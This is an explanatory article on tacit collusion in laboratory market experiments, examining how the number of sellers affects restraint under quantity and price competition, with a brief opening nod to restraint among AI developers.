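# How the number of firms affects tacit collusion in market experiments, and what this implies for restraint among AI developers

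## What is tacit collusion, and why might the number of firms matter?

Tacit collusion occurs when competing sellers keep prices above, or output below, the level that one-off competition would produce, without any agreement or communication between them. In explicit collusion, sellers reach the same result by talking and agreeing, as the members of a cartel do. Both harm buyers. Most countries ban cartels, the United States through the Sherman Act and the European Union through Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. But tacit collusion involves no identifiable illegal act for prosecutors to target, as Horstmann (2016) notes in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*. Authorities therefore try to prevent it, mostly through merger control. European court decisions call it "collective dominance" and American ones call it "coordinated effects",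 according to Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007) in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*.

The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion is much less sharp in economic theory. No court will enforce an illegal agreement, so a cartel member has the same incentive to stop colluding as a firm that colludes without an agreement. For this reason, as Fonseca and Normann (2012) observe in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, models of repeated competition often have the same set of equilibria whether or not the firms can talk. Talking may still help firms settle on one of those equilibria, but theorists dispute how much it helps.

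Economists have long believed that collusion, whether tacit or explicit, is easier when there are few firms. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) put the number of competitors first when they listed the relevant factors for the European Commission. It is harder to say how few firms are few enough. The main evidence comes from laboratory markets, in which pairs of sellers often hold back from competing and groups of four rarely do. A similar question arises about the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models, any of which might slow down if it expected the others to do the same.

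### Chamberlin's small group

The belief owes much to the Harvard economist Edward Chamberlin, whose *Duopoly* (1929) analysed two sellers under several assumptions about what each takes into account. A seller who treats the rival's price or output as given will compete, with results that depend on the details. A seller who considers its total influence on the price, including the rival's response, sees that a price cut would only bring the rival's price down too. If both sellers reason like this, both charge the monopoly price. Chamberlin called this case "mutual dependence recognised". *Oligopoly, Mutual Dependence and Tacit Collusion* (Chirat and Guicherd, 2021) traces how his Harvard colleagues built a theory of tacit collusion on it over the next two decades.

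The number of firms matters because it affects how rivals respond to a price cut. In a large group, a seller that cuts its price takes a few customers from each of many competitors, none of whom loses enough to react. In a small group, rivals notice the loss, and the prospect of their response may deter the seller from cutting its price. Chamberlin denied that this restraint involved any co-operation. The essay *E H Chamberlin* quotes his comparison with a chess player who rejects a move because the opponent's reply would hurt, and whom nobody would accuse of conspiring with the opponent. He conceded that the outcome is indeterminate when sellers do not know how far-sighted their rivals are or how soon they will respond, and he did not specify how many sellers make a small group.

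### Two kinds of market

Measuring how collusive a market is requires knowing how it would look without collusion. That benchmark depends on what the firms choose, such as prices or quantities.

In a Cournot market, firms simultaneously choose how much to produce, and their total output sets the price. Suppose the price is 100 − Q, where Q is total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. The margin on each unit is then 99 − Q, and three benchmarks follow.

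The collusive outcome maximises the firms' joint profit, (99 − Q)Q, which peaks at Q = 49.5, halfway between 0 and 99. At that quantity, the price is 50.5 and joint profit is about 2,450. The number of firms doesn't change these figures, only how many ways the profit has to be split.

In the competitive outcome, also called Walrasian, price equals marginal cost. Here that means a price of 1, a total output of 99 and no profit for any firm.

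The Nash outcome lies between them. In it, no firm could earn more in that round by changing only its own choice. If a firm's rivals together produce R, the firm earns (99 − R − q)q from producing q, so it earns the most when q = (99 − R)/2. When all n firms do this and produce equal amounts, R is (n − 1)q, so each firm produces 99/(n + 1) and the total is 99n/(n + 1). The total is 66 for two firms, 74.25 for three, 79.2 for four and 82.5 for five.

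Nash output exceeds collusive output because a firm that sells an extra unit keeps all the revenue from that unit but shares the loss from the resulting fall in price with its rivals. With more rivals, a larger share of that loss falls on them, so total output rises with the number of firms even if none of them collude. The number effect is a separate phenomenon, the fall in tacit collusion as the number of firms in a market rises. Finding only that four sellers produce more than two therefore doesn't show whether they collude less.

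In a Bertrand market, firms choose prices instead. If their goods are identical, the seller with the lowest price gets all the buyers, and sellers tied for the lowest price share them. A firm gains by slightly undercutting any rival price above cost, so the Nash price falls to 1 (or one price step above it, if prices are in whole units). The Nash and competitive outcomes are therefore the same whether there are two firms or five. If the number of firms does affect prices in such a market, the cause must be something other than a change in the Nash price.

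### What happens in a laboratory market

Tacit collusion is hard to detect in real industries because there is no agreement to find and observers rarely know what the competitive price would have been. Fonseca and Normann point out that cartel data cover only industries whose firms chose to form a cartel, got caught and faced prosecution. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the demand curve and so knows the competitive price and other benchmarks exactly.

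The participants, usually students, act as firms and earn money in proportion to their profits. Fonseca and Normann had 168 students at the University of Exeter set prices in markets of two, four, six or eight firms. The computer simulated 300 buyers, each willing to pay up to 100 for one unit, and production cost nothing. Each round, every participant chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100, then saw every firm's price and profit in their market. Sessions lasted about an hour, and participants earned £13.71 on average. Quantity-setting experiments are similar. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022) gave participants a payoff table, a profit calculator and 30 seconds for each decision, and ran the market for 20 rounds.

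Collusion in experiments depends heavily on how participants are matched. Under fixed matching, they face the same rivals every round, so a seller can reward restraint and punish aggression. Under random matching, the experimenter draws new rivals each round, so a seller who holds back will probably not meet the same rivals in the next round, when they could return the favour. Most studies of collusion use fixed matching for that reason. How the session ends also matters. Some experimenters announce the number of rounds in advance, while others use a random draw after each round to decide whether to run another.

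### Measuring restraint

The simplest measure for a Cournot market is the output ratio, which is actual total output divided by Nash output. A ratio below 1 means restraint, and a ratio above 1 means fiercer competition than Nash. The ratio can mislead when comparing markets with different numbers of firms, because full collusion doesn't always produce the same value. In the example, full collusion gives 49.5/66 = 0.75 with two firms but 49.5/82.5 = 0.60 with five.

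The degree of tacit collusion addresses this by measuring how far a market has moved from a benchmark towards the collusive outcome, with 0 at the benchmark and 1 at full collusion. If two firms produce 60 units in total and four firms produce 72, both markets have an output ratio of 0.91. With Nash as the benchmark, the two firms have moved 6 of the 16.5 units between the Nash output of 66 and the collusive output of 49.5, a degree of 0.36. The four firms have moved 7.2 of the 29.7 units between 79.2 and 49.5, a degree of 0.24. The two markets therefore show equal restraint by the output ratio, but the two-firm market shows more by the degree of tacit collusion.

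The choice of benchmark, meaning the outcome that counts as zero collusion, can matter even more. *How Much Collusion. A Meta-Analysis On Oligopoly Experiments*, which draws on some 700 experimental settings, expresses results as a percentage of the distance from the competitive outcome to the outcome that is best for the firms jointly. On that scale, n firms that play Nash already score 2/(n + 1), or 67% for two firms and 40% for four. Treating those scores as a measure of restraint would suggest that restraint falls sharply as the number of firms rises, even though firms playing Nash show none.

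These measures describe what firms did. The Friedman index, named after the economist James Friedman, describes what they had reason to do. It divides the gain from colluding instead of playing Nash by the extra one-round gain from cheating on collusion:

F = (collusive profit − Nash profit) / (cheating profit − collusive profit)

With two firms in the example, each collusive firm produces 24.75 and earns about 1,225, compared with 1,089 at the Nash equilibrium. If one firm cheats while its rival stays at 24.75, its best output is (99 − 24.75)/2 = 37.125, which earns it about 1,378. F is therefore 136/153, or 0.89. With n firms, the cheating firm's best output is 99(n + 1)/(4n), and F simplifies to 4n/(n + 1)². The 99 cancels out, so F depends only on the number of firms, as long as demand is linear, unit cost is constant and the firms are alike. Hanaki and Masiliūnas used a different demand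 curve, with an intercept of 81, and report the same values of 0.89 for two firms and 0.64 for four.

### How patient do the firms have to be?

In the usual theory of collusion, the threat of retaliation keeps firms from cheating. Every firm starts at the collusive outcome and stays there as long as all the others do. If any firm cheats, all of them switch to Nash play permanently. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy.

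Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a firm puts on profit one round ahead relative to profit now. Write T for the extra profit from cheating once (the bottom line of the index) and G for the gain from collusion in each round (the top line). A cheat collects T immediately and loses G in every later round. Those losses are worth δG + δ²G + δ³G and so on, which sums to δG/(1 − δ). Collusion holds if the loss is at least as large as the gain:

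δG/(1 − δ) ≥ T

Since F = G/T, dividing both sides by T gives δF ≥ 1 − δ, and therefore

δ ≥ 1/(1 + F)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the smallest weight on future profit at which the threat of returning to Nash play can sustain collusion. With the Cournot value of F, it equals (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

In Bertrand competition with identical goods, each of n colluding firms earns M/n, where M is the monopoly profit. A firm that slightly undercuts the others earns almost all of M, and firms earn nothing in the Nash equilibrium. F is therefore 1/(n − 1), and the critical discount factor is (n − 1)/n.

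| Firms | Nash total output | Nash profit per firm | Collusive profit per firm | Cheating profit | F (Cournot) | Critical δ, Cournot | Critical δ, Bertrand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 1,089 | 1,225 | 1,378 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 74.25 | 613 | 817 | 1,089 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 392 | 613 | 957 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 82.5 | 272 | 490 | 882 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
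| 6 | 84.86 | 200 | 408 | 834 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

*Profits are for the Cournot example with price 100 − Q and unit cost 1.*

Larger groups have more to gain from colluding. Collusion raises profits by an eighth for two Cournot firms and by four-fifths for five, because five competing firms earn so little. But collusion is harder to sustain in a larger group because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gain from colluding. From two firms to four, the gain from collusion rises from 136 to 221 per firm per round, while the extra profit from cheating rises from 153 to 345.

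In an experiment, a random stopping rule can stand in for discounting, since a profit that may never arrive is worth less. Fonseca and Normann guaranteed 20 rounds in each market, after which each further round had a 5/6 chance of taking place. If that probability serves as δ, the Bertrand formula implies that collusion is possible among two, four or six firms, with six exactly at the threshold, but not among eight, which would need a δ of at least 0.875.

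### A slope without a step

The Cournot column rises from 0.53 to 0.67 in small, shrinking steps, with no jump at three or four firms. The Bertrand column rises faster, and its largest step is from two firms to three, but it also follows a smooth formula. Any particular level of patience does produce a cut-off, but where it falls depends on δ. Cournot firms with a δ of 0.6 could sustain collusion in a group of three but not four, while those with a δ of 0.65 could sustain it in a group of five but not six. The theory therefore gives no general reason why restraint should collapse once a third or fourth seller arrives. A company that sets its price once a year and discounts the future at 10 per cent has a δ of about 0.91, which is above every threshold in the table.

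Adding firms does not always raise the threshold. Fonseca and Normann mention models of price competition between firms with limited capacity in which adding firms makes collusion easier to sustain. And a discount factor above the threshold shows only that collusion is possible. Playing Nash in every round is also an equilibrium, as are many outcomes between that and full collusion. We cannot tell from the formula which of these the firms will reach, or how they would reach it without communicating.

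A known last round is a much bigger problem for the theory. In round 20 of a 20-round Cournot market, there is no future left to protect, so each firm plays Nash. Everyone can foresee this, so restraint in round 19 will not be rewarded in round 20, and each firm plays Nash in round 19 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, whether there are two firms or five and whatever the discount factor. Hanaki and Masiliūnas accordingly note that their 20-round markets, like most earlier experimental markets, have no collusive equilibrium.

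When pairs of students restrain their output in a market that they know will end, the result needs explaining just as much as the failure of larger groups does. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) suggested that explaining human strategic behaviour seems to require a theory of limited rationality. If that is right, a threshold derived for perfectly rational firms with an endless future is at best a rough measure of the temptation to produce more in the laboratory, and whether people respond to it has to be tested.

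### Selten's line between four and six

Selten (1973) developed a theory in which the number of firms makes a sharp difference. In *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition*, he objected that the distinction between small and large groups was unsatisfactory without a stated boundary. His answer for the linear Cournot market is in the paper's subtitle, "where 4 are few and 6 are many".

The model has three stages. First, each firm decides whether to take part in cartel bargaining, without knowing the others' decisions. The firms that take part then propose quotas (upper limits on output), and a set of quotas becomes binding if every firm it covers has proposed that same set. Finally, all the firms choose their outputs, and cartel members cannot exceed their quotas.

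Each firm must decide whether to join the cartel. In the running example, a cartel of all n firms produces 49.5 and each member earns 2,450/n. If one firm stays out, the others still do best by producing 49.5 in total. The outsider adds 24.75, the price drops to 25.75, and the outsider earns about 613. With three firms, each member of the full cartel earns 817, so a firm does better by joining. With four, each member also earns 613, so a firm loses nothing by joining. With five, each member earns only 490, so each firm would rather stay out while the other four restrict their output. Those four would still form a cartel, because each would earn 306, compared with 272 if there were no cartel.

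In Selten's solution, with up to four firms, every firm joins the cartel and the market reaches the collusive outcome. With five, each firm joins with a probability of 0.53, and an effective cartel forms about 22 per cent of the time, usually with one firm outside it. With six, an effective cartel forms about 1 per cent of the time.

Part of this sharp drop comes from how Selten chose among equilibria. With five firms, there are equilibria in which four particular firms join and the fifth stays out, and even the four insiders earn slightly more than in the solution he selected. Selten set those equilibria aside because he thought identical firms should behave identically, and no firm has more reason than another to accept the insider's less profitable role. Real firms with a shared history, or with one obvious maverick among them, might well settle on such an arrangement. Selten also expected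 the dividing line to move with the cost and demand functions.

Selten's model assumes that a quota agreement, once reached, "cannot be broken", and this is the assumption that matters most for tacit collusion. It removes the temptation to cheat, which the Friedman index measures, and leaves only the temptation to stay out of the agreement. The model therefore describes enforceable cartels. Sellers who cannot talk cannot agree on quotas, so the model gives no reason to expect their dividing line to fall at five sellers, and in the experiments it falls at a smaller number.

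## What happens when sellers set quantities?

Chamberlin also ran the first published market experiments, in 1948, but he was studying competitive markets rather than small groups. In 1959, Austin Hoggatt, and separately Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten, tested markets with three competitors. According to Plott's *Industrial Organization Theory and Experimental Economics* (1982), their results gave the first experimental evidence that the Cournot model might describe such markets reasonably well. Because every market had three sellers, neither study could show whether the number of sellers mattered. The economist Lawrence Fouraker and the psychologist Sidney Siegel compared markets of two and three firms in *Bargaining Behavior* (1963).

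### Fouraker and Siegel's pairs and trios

Each participant chose an output from 8 to 32 units and read the resulting profit from a table. The profit in cents was 0.04q(60 − Q), where q was the participant's own output and Q the market total. The collusive total was therefore 30 and the competitive total 60, whether there were two firms or three. The Nash total was 40 for two firms and 45 for three. Participants could not communicate and faced the same rivals for 25 rounds, the first three of which were unpaid trials.

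Fouraker and Siegel also varied whether the table listed only a participant's own profits (partial information) or the rivals' profits as well (full information). They ran each version with 16 pairs and 11 trios. Nobody took part twice, so the four experiments involved 130 people.

With partial information, most pairs ended up close to Nash. In the second-to-last round, Fouraker and Siegel counted the total output of 14 of the 16 pairs as supporting the Nash prediction. The trios also leaned towards Nash, though less clearly. Gates and Westcott (1981), in *Extended Optima and Equilibria for Continuous Games, III. Comparison with Bargaining Experiments*, found the result for pairs unsurprising. A seller that cannot see its rival's profit has little to go on except its own, and two sellers that each maximise their own profit against the other's last output will converge on Nash. They also warned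 that a pair's total can match the Nash prediction even when neither seller chooses its Nash output of 20, as when outputs of 25 and 15 add up to 40.

Total output varied much more when sellers had full information. *An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis* (Holt, 1982) lists the total output of every fully informed market in the same round. The pairs produced 25, 30, 30, 32, 33, 38, 39, 40, 40, 44, 45, 49, 50, 55, 59 and 60. The trios produced 40, 44, 46, 47, 51, 58, 59, 59, 62, 63 and 70. The table below sorts them by the nearest benchmark.

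| Full-information markets | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of markets | 16 | 11 |
| Nash total output | 40 | 45 |
| Average total output | 41.8 | 54.5 |
| Output ratio | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Nearest the collusive outcome | 5 | 0 |
| Nearest the Nash outcome | 7 | 5 |
| Nearest the competitive outcome | 3 | 6 |

*One pair, at 50, was halfway between the Nash and competitive outcomes.*

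Almost a third of the pairs were close to full collusion, but the aggressive pairs offset them, so pairs were on average slightly more competitive than the Nash equilibrium predicts. An average output ratio near 1 can therefore hide a good deal of collusion, so it helps to sort the markets individually. The average for trios hid no such collusion, since only two of the 11 trios produced less than the Nash total, and three produced so much that every seller lost money.

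Seeing a rival's profit seems to make some people want to beat it. Holt asked participants in his own experiment to explain their choices. One who was producing 9 units instead of the Nash output of 8 wrote that doing so cost only a cent and "keeps the other firm's profits down". Fully informed sellers can also copy whichever rival earned the most, which tends to raise output.

Sellers in these pairs rarely let their rivals exploit them. Gates and Westcott examined fully informed pairs whose total output fell between the collusive and competitive levels. In about 12 per cent of these cases, one seller produced less than its most profitable response to the other's output, while the other produced more than its most profitable response. If choices had been spread evenly over the same range, the figure would have been 28 per cent. Gates and Westcott suggest that sellers discipline each other.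 If one expands to raise its profit, the other can often adjust its output to recover its loss and leave the first worse off than before. They acknowledge that random choice is an easy standard to beat, and their theory allows for mutual aggression as well as mutual restraint. Still, the pattern suggests that sellers who held back seldom did so for long unless their rivals also held back.

### Problems with the payoff table

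Some of the gap between pairs and trios may come from the design, which capped each participant's output at 32 units. Holt pointed out that, with this cap, a seller in a pair could cut output to 15 and be sure of at least 7.5 cents a round, whatever the rival did, and so never had to accept the zero profit of the competitive outcome. In a trio, the two rivals could produce 64 units between them, and no choice guaranteed a profit.

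This objection could help explain why six trios but only three pairs came closest to the competitive outcome, but it doesn't obviously explain why five pairs and no trios came closest to the collusive one. Holt also found that rounding in the table had created a second symmetric Nash outcome, at a total of 44 for pairs and 48 for trios. The average total was between the two Nash totals for pairs but well above both for trios.

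### How a pair comes to hold back

Holt's own duopoly experiment shows how restraint develops, or fails to develop, from round to round. He recruited 24 students at the University of Minnesota and gave them full information. The collusive output was 6 units each, the Nash output 8, and the competitive output 12. From the seventh round on, each round had a one-in-six chance of being the last, decided by the throw of a die.

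In one pair, both sellers reached 6 units in round 5 and stayed there until the market closed after round 13. Holt then matched 16 of the students with new rivals. One member of the successful pair started at 6 again, but the new rival kept producing 9. In round 4 this student jumped to 19 units, apparently out of frustration, and then returned to 6. The rival came down only to about 8, and the student eventually gave up and produced 8 as well. One of the eight pairs in this second market produced the collusive output in all nine rounds. The pairs' average total output in the last round was 15.75, just under the Nash total of 16.

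Holt had 12 other participants use the same payoff table but meet a different rival each round. By the tenth round, seven of them chose exactly the Nash output, and no collusion succeeded in the later rounds. This fits the idea that restraint depends on expecting to meet the same rival again, although these participants, unlike the others, had already taken part in duopoly experiments.

### Two, three, four and five firms in one design

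Comparing market sizes across studies is awkward because the studies also differ in demand, information and length. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, dealt with this by running markets of two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. The title plays on Selten's "4 are few and 6 are many". They had 84 participants, enough for six markets of each size, who faced the same rivals for 25 rounds. Demand and cost were the same as in the running example. (Their 2001 working paper prints a Nash total of 66.67 for two firms instead of 66, which would make duopolies look about 1 per cent more restrained than they were.)

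After each round, participants learned their rivals' total output but not what each rival had produced or earned. In a duopoly, that total is the other seller's output, so a seller can see any cheating. In a larger market, a seller can tell that someone has expanded but not who. Fouraker and Siegel's tables also grouped each seller's two rivals together in three-seller markets. In both experiments, sellers in larger markets may therefore have colluded less partly because it was hard to tell who had cheated, as well as because they were more tempted to cheat.

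Two of the six duopolies were collusive, and the others mostly settled near Nash. None of the 18 larger markets was collusive. Markets with three firms tended to produce about the Nash total, an output ratio of around 1. Markets with four or five firms typically produced that total or more, according to the summary that Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2014) published with their data under the same title. Some of these four- and five-firm markets came close to the competitive total of 99, an output ratio of 1.25 for four firms and 1.20 for five.

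Two collusive markets are too few to support a firm conclusion. If collusion were equally likely in markets of any size, the chance that the two collusive markets among the 24 would both be duopolies is 15 in 276, or about 5 per cent. Counting only the duopolies and three-firm markets, the chance is 23 per cent. The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that markets with two firms differ from those with three or more, but very little evidence that they differ from those with exactly three.

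Fouraker and Siegel's fully informed markets compare two firms with three directly. Five of those 27 markets ended up near the collusive outcome, and all five were pairs. If the number of firms made no difference, the chance of all five being pairs would also be about 5 per cent. The chance of both experiments coming out this way by luck is roughly 3 in 1,000. That figure depends on a single late round being representative of each of Fouraker and Siegel's markets, and it cannot rule out an effect of their payoff table.

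The difference between three-firm and four-firm markets is less certain. Huck and colleagues found no significant difference in total output between them over all 25 rounds, although output should be about 5 units higher with four firms even if every firm plays Nash. Six markets of each size are evidently too few to detect a change of that size reliably, so deciding whether three firms behave more like two or like four requires data pooled from many studies.

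### Earlier and later experiments

Huck and colleagues also reviewed others' earlier Cournot experiments. In the 2001 version of the review, the average output ratio is 0.936 for two firms, 1.028 for three, 1.029 for four and 1.050 for five. Most of the increase comes with the third firm, and the fourth adds almost nothing, so these averages support calling three firms "many" as much as they support calling four "many". However, the averages combine experiments with different rules, so some of the variation between market sizes may be variation between experiments.

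Later work has repeated the main finding. Hanaki and Masiliūnas list several quantity-setting studies in which smaller markets were more collusive. Le Coq and Orzen (2006) found that duopolies produced less than the Nash quantity and four-firm markets produced more. In van Koten and Ortmann's markets (2013), output exceeded Nash with four firms but not with two or three. In their baseline markets, Roux and Thöni (2015) replicated the results of Huck and colleagues. Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found that output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two, so collusion seems to decline gradually as firms are added rather than drop sharply after the second. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found collusion more often in duopolies than in three-firm markets, but the difference was not significant among the managers they tested. The direction of the effect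 is therefore well supported, and the small sample in the 2004 experiment matters less.

### How much collusion is there in a duopoly?

"Two are few" means only that some duopolies collude without communicating, and that larger markets hardly ever do. Four of the six duopolies in the 2004 experiment did not collude, and neither did most of Fouraker and Siegel's pairs or most of Holt's.

In the running example, the review's average of 0.936 for duopolies means a total output of about 61.8 units, compared with 66 at Nash and 49.5 under full collusion. The degree of tacit collusion is then about 0.26, with Nash as the benchmark. Buyers would pay about 38 per unit instead of the Nash price of 34, still well below the collusive price of 50.5, and each seller would earn about 6 per cent more than at Nash.

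An average of this size could mean that the typical pair holds back a little, but it would be almost the same if a quarter of pairs colluded fully and the rest played Nash. The two collusive duopolies out of six, and the wide scatter among Fouraker and Siegel's fully informed pairs, suggest that the average reflects real differences between pairs. Two sellers can therefore collude tacitly, but knowing that a market has two sellers is a poor guide to whether they will.

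## What happens when sellers set prices?

Restraint is riskier when sellers set prices than when they set quantities. In the running example, two colluding sellers each earn about 1,225. If they set quantities, a seller who cheats earns at most about 1,378 and leaves the other with about 919. If they set prices and sell identical goods, a seller who undercuts by one step doubles its profit to about 2,450 and leaves the other with nothing.

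When sellers of identical goods set prices, the Nash price is about equal to cost even with only two sellers. *Price Competition and Market Concentration* (Dufwenberg and Gneezy, 1998) explains that economists call this the Bertrand paradox because real markets rarely look like that. The low Nash price makes identical-goods markets a hard test for tacit collusion.

### Pairs and larger groups

Besides their quantity-setting markets, Fouraker and Siegel ran price-setting markets in which each seller faced the same rivals for 15 rounds. According to *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot* (Suetens and Potters, 2007), they chose costs that would encourage competition. A seller paid a fixed cost of 13 if it made any sales and 25 if it sold nothing. At the collusive price of 3.50, each seller in a pair earned 36. If one cut its price to 3, it earned 83 and the other lost 25.

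Many pairs kept prices up anyway. Horstmann calculates that the average degree of tacit collusion, measured against the Nash benchmark, was 0.41 for the 17 fully informed pairs. It was 0.04 for the 10 fully informed trios, whose members lost money on average. When sellers did not know their rivals' profits, the figures were 0.15 for pairs and 0.02 for trios. Suetens and Potters average the prices of all the sellers in a market and get higher values (0.52 and 0.18 with full information), but the ordering is the same.

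Dolbear and colleagues (1968) used differentiated goods, so a price cut won over only some of a rival's customers. They ran markets of two, four and sixteen firms for 15 rounds. According to Horstmann, the degree of tacit collusion in rounds 8 to 12 was 0.30 in 18 pairs, but collusion disappeared in nine groups of four (−0.04). The comparison is unusually clean because the Nash benchmark and the Friedman index, a measure of the temptation to undercut, were the same in both sizes of market. Horstmann's figures imply that the Nash price lay about 29 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the collusive one, and the Friedman index was 1.25.

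Dufwenberg and Gneezy used identical goods and random matching. Over ten rounds, the degree of tacit collusion was 0.26 with two sellers, 0.07 with three and 0.08 with four. After participants had some chance to learn, prices came close to the Bertrand prediction with three or four sellers, but not with two.

Reciprocity can hardly explain why these pairs kept prices up, because rivals were redrawn every round. Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest bounded rationality, which could also explain why the number of sellers matters. Suppose a seller thinks each rival has an even chance of charging more than it does. It would expect to have the lowest price half the time against one rival, but only one time in eight against three, so a fairly high price that is a reasonable gamble in a pair is a poor one in a group of four. Some of what looks like collusion in pairs may therefore be optimism about a single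 rival's price.

The markets in Davis (2006), *Pure Numbers Effects, Market Power, and Tacit Collusion in Posted Offer Markets*, ran far longer, with the same rivals for 220 rounds. Markets with three or four sellers were persistently competitive, and even those with two often were.

| Price-setting experiment | Matching | Two sellers | Three sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouraker and Siegel, full information | Fixed | 0.41 | 0.04 | – |
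| Fouraker and Siegel, partial information | Fixed | 0.15 | 0.02 | – |
| Dolbear and colleagues | Fixed | 0.30 | – | −0.04 |
| Dufwenberg and Gneezy | Random | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Davis | Fixed | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

*Degree of tacit collusion based on prices, with Nash as the benchmark, as calculated by Horstmann.*

The values for pairs range from 0.11 to 0.41, but those for larger groups are all within 0.08 of zero. Fonseca and Normann's markets without communication fit this pattern, at 0.50 for pairs and 0.06 for groups of four. These experiments differ in length, information, costs and matching, so a quirk of any one design is unlikely to have produced the gap.

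Davis found one exception, in markets where a seller could gain by raising its price alone. In those markets, tacit collusion was weaker when the market was more concentrated. The figures in the table come from markets where no seller could gain this way. Davis attributes the difference to how much spare capacity the sellers had.

### When more sellers should mean higher prices

In some markets, theory predicts that prices rise with the number of sellers. Orzen (2007), in *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies*, tested one such market. Some buyers were "convenience shoppers" who ignored price differences, while the rest looked for the cheapest seller.

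A simple version shows why more sellers could push prices up. Suppose production costs nothing and every buyer will pay up to 100. Half the buyers are convenience shoppers, split evenly among the sellers, and the rest are bargain hunters. No single price is stable. Sellers charging the same price would each want to undercut the others, but once prices fall far enough, a seller does better by giving up on the bargain hunters and charging its convenience shoppers 100. In the Nash outcome, sellers therefore vary their prices at random. A seller with more rivals is less likely to be the cheapest, so it chooses a high price more often. The average posted price is about 55 with two sellers and 65 with four.

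In Orzen's experiment, groups of four posted higher prices than pairs under random matching, as the theory predicts. Fixed matching left prices in groups of four about the same but raised them substantially in pairs. The predicted difference disappeared, and towards the end of the 90 rounds pairs were charging more than groups of four.

By Horstmann's calculation, the degree of tacit collusion in pairs was 0.11 under random matching and 0.35 under fixed matching. It was about zero in groups of four under both kinds of matching. Only the matching changed, so the comparison is good evidence that repeated play helps two sellers collude but does little for four. Under random matching, posted prices alone would have wrongly suggested that the larger groups were colluding more.

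### Rising costs and the price of 24

The usual argument for undercutting depends on extra buyers being cheap to serve. If each additional unit costs more than the last, a seller who takes the whole market may earn less than by sharing it.

Suppose that buyers want 100 − p units at price p, that producing q units costs q²/2, and that the seller with the lowest price has to serve all buyers. Two sellers charging 40 supply 30 units each and earn 750 each. If one drops its price to 39, it has to supply all 61 units and its profit falls to about 519. If it charges more than 40, it sells nothing. A price of 40 is therefore a Nash outcome, and so is every other price from 20 to about 43. With four sellers, the range runs from about 11 to 38. The theory no longer predicts a single price, and the two ranges largely overlap.

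*24. Pricing in Bertrand competition with increasing marginal costs* (Abbink and Brandts, 2008) reports an experiment in which fixed groups of two, three or four sellers set prices for 50 rounds, with marginal costs that rose with output. Average prices were lower and collusive outcomes less common in larger groups, but prices stayed well above the competitive level even with four sellers. In markets of three or four, the most common price was 24, which standard equilibrium theories do not specifically predict.

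Abbink and Brandts offer two explanations. Sellers may have copied one another, or they may have settled on 24 as an obvious common choice (a focal point). They found signs of both. Their imitation model implies that prices would stay at 24 only temporarily and eventually fall to the competitive level. The experiment supports a number effect, but it also shows that larger groups do not always compete prices down to cost. Because many prices are Nash outcomes in such a market, a price above the competitive level is not by itself evidence of collusion.

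### Falling costs and other recent experiments

In *Sharing rules in Bertrand duopolies with increasing returns*, Orland (2025) studied the opposite case, in which average cost falls as output grows. Every seller who produced anything paid a fixed cost of 25, plus 1 per unit. The 100 participants formed 50 fixed pairs and set prices from 0 to 9 for 40 rounds. When both sellers in a pair charged the same price, half the pairs split the buyers, and in the other half a random draw gave one seller the whole market.

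Splitting the market is wasteful here because both sellers pay the fixed cost. Two sellers who both charged 9 earned €0.18 each if they split the buyers, but an average of €0.50 each with the random draw. A seller who undercut the other earned about €1.00 under either rule. Orland therefore expected the random draw to lead to higher prices. The random draw did make sellers match prices more often, in 28 per cent of rounds rather than 14 per cent, but seldom at high prices. The average market price was 4.89 with the random draw and 5.34 with splitting, which did not support the prediction.

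Under both rules, prices ended up between 30 and 40 per cent of the way from the Nash price of about 3 to the monopoly price, in line with earlier duopolies. A few pairs shared the market by taking turns, with one seller charging 9 while the other charged 8.75. When sellers split the buyers, pairs alternated like this in 3.4 of the 40 rounds on average, but the median pair never did. As in the quantity-setting experiments, the average combines a few successful pairs with many that never coordinated. Orland did not vary the number of sellers, so the experiment can't show whether larger groups would have done worse.

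Another recent experiment suggests that sellers who cooperate in one market may avoid price competition in another, even without repeated play. In *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices*, Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues (2024) let participants make binding agreements in one market and observed their prices in a different one. Prices in the second market could stay above the competitive level even when sellers met there only once and could not discuss prices. The effect was most likely when competition was neither very weak nor very strong. This differs from tacit collusion because the sellers did have an agreement, though it did not cover those prices.

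### Do price setters collude more than quantity setters?

Suetens and Potters argue that sellers collude more when they set prices than when they set quantities. They compared the two kinds of market within four studies that each used the same procedures for both. Measured against the Nash equilibrium, price setters colluded more in all but one comparison. Fouraker and Siegel's fully informed pairs, for example, had a degree of tacit collusion of 0.52 when they set prices and −0.24 when they set quantities. By the Friedman index, the price setters had a stronger temptation to cheat (0.77, against 1.00 for the quantity setters), so that temptation does not explain why they colluded more.

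With four sellers, price setters collude more than quantity setters only in a relative sense. Two of the studies used groups of four and told participants what each rival had chosen and earned. Price setters scored 0.04 in one and −0.05 in the other, which is close to Nash play. They ranked higher because quantity setters competed more aggressively than Nash, at −0.23 and −0.50. The result for larger groups therefore mostly reflects aggressive quantity setters and gives little reason to expect four price setters to hold back.

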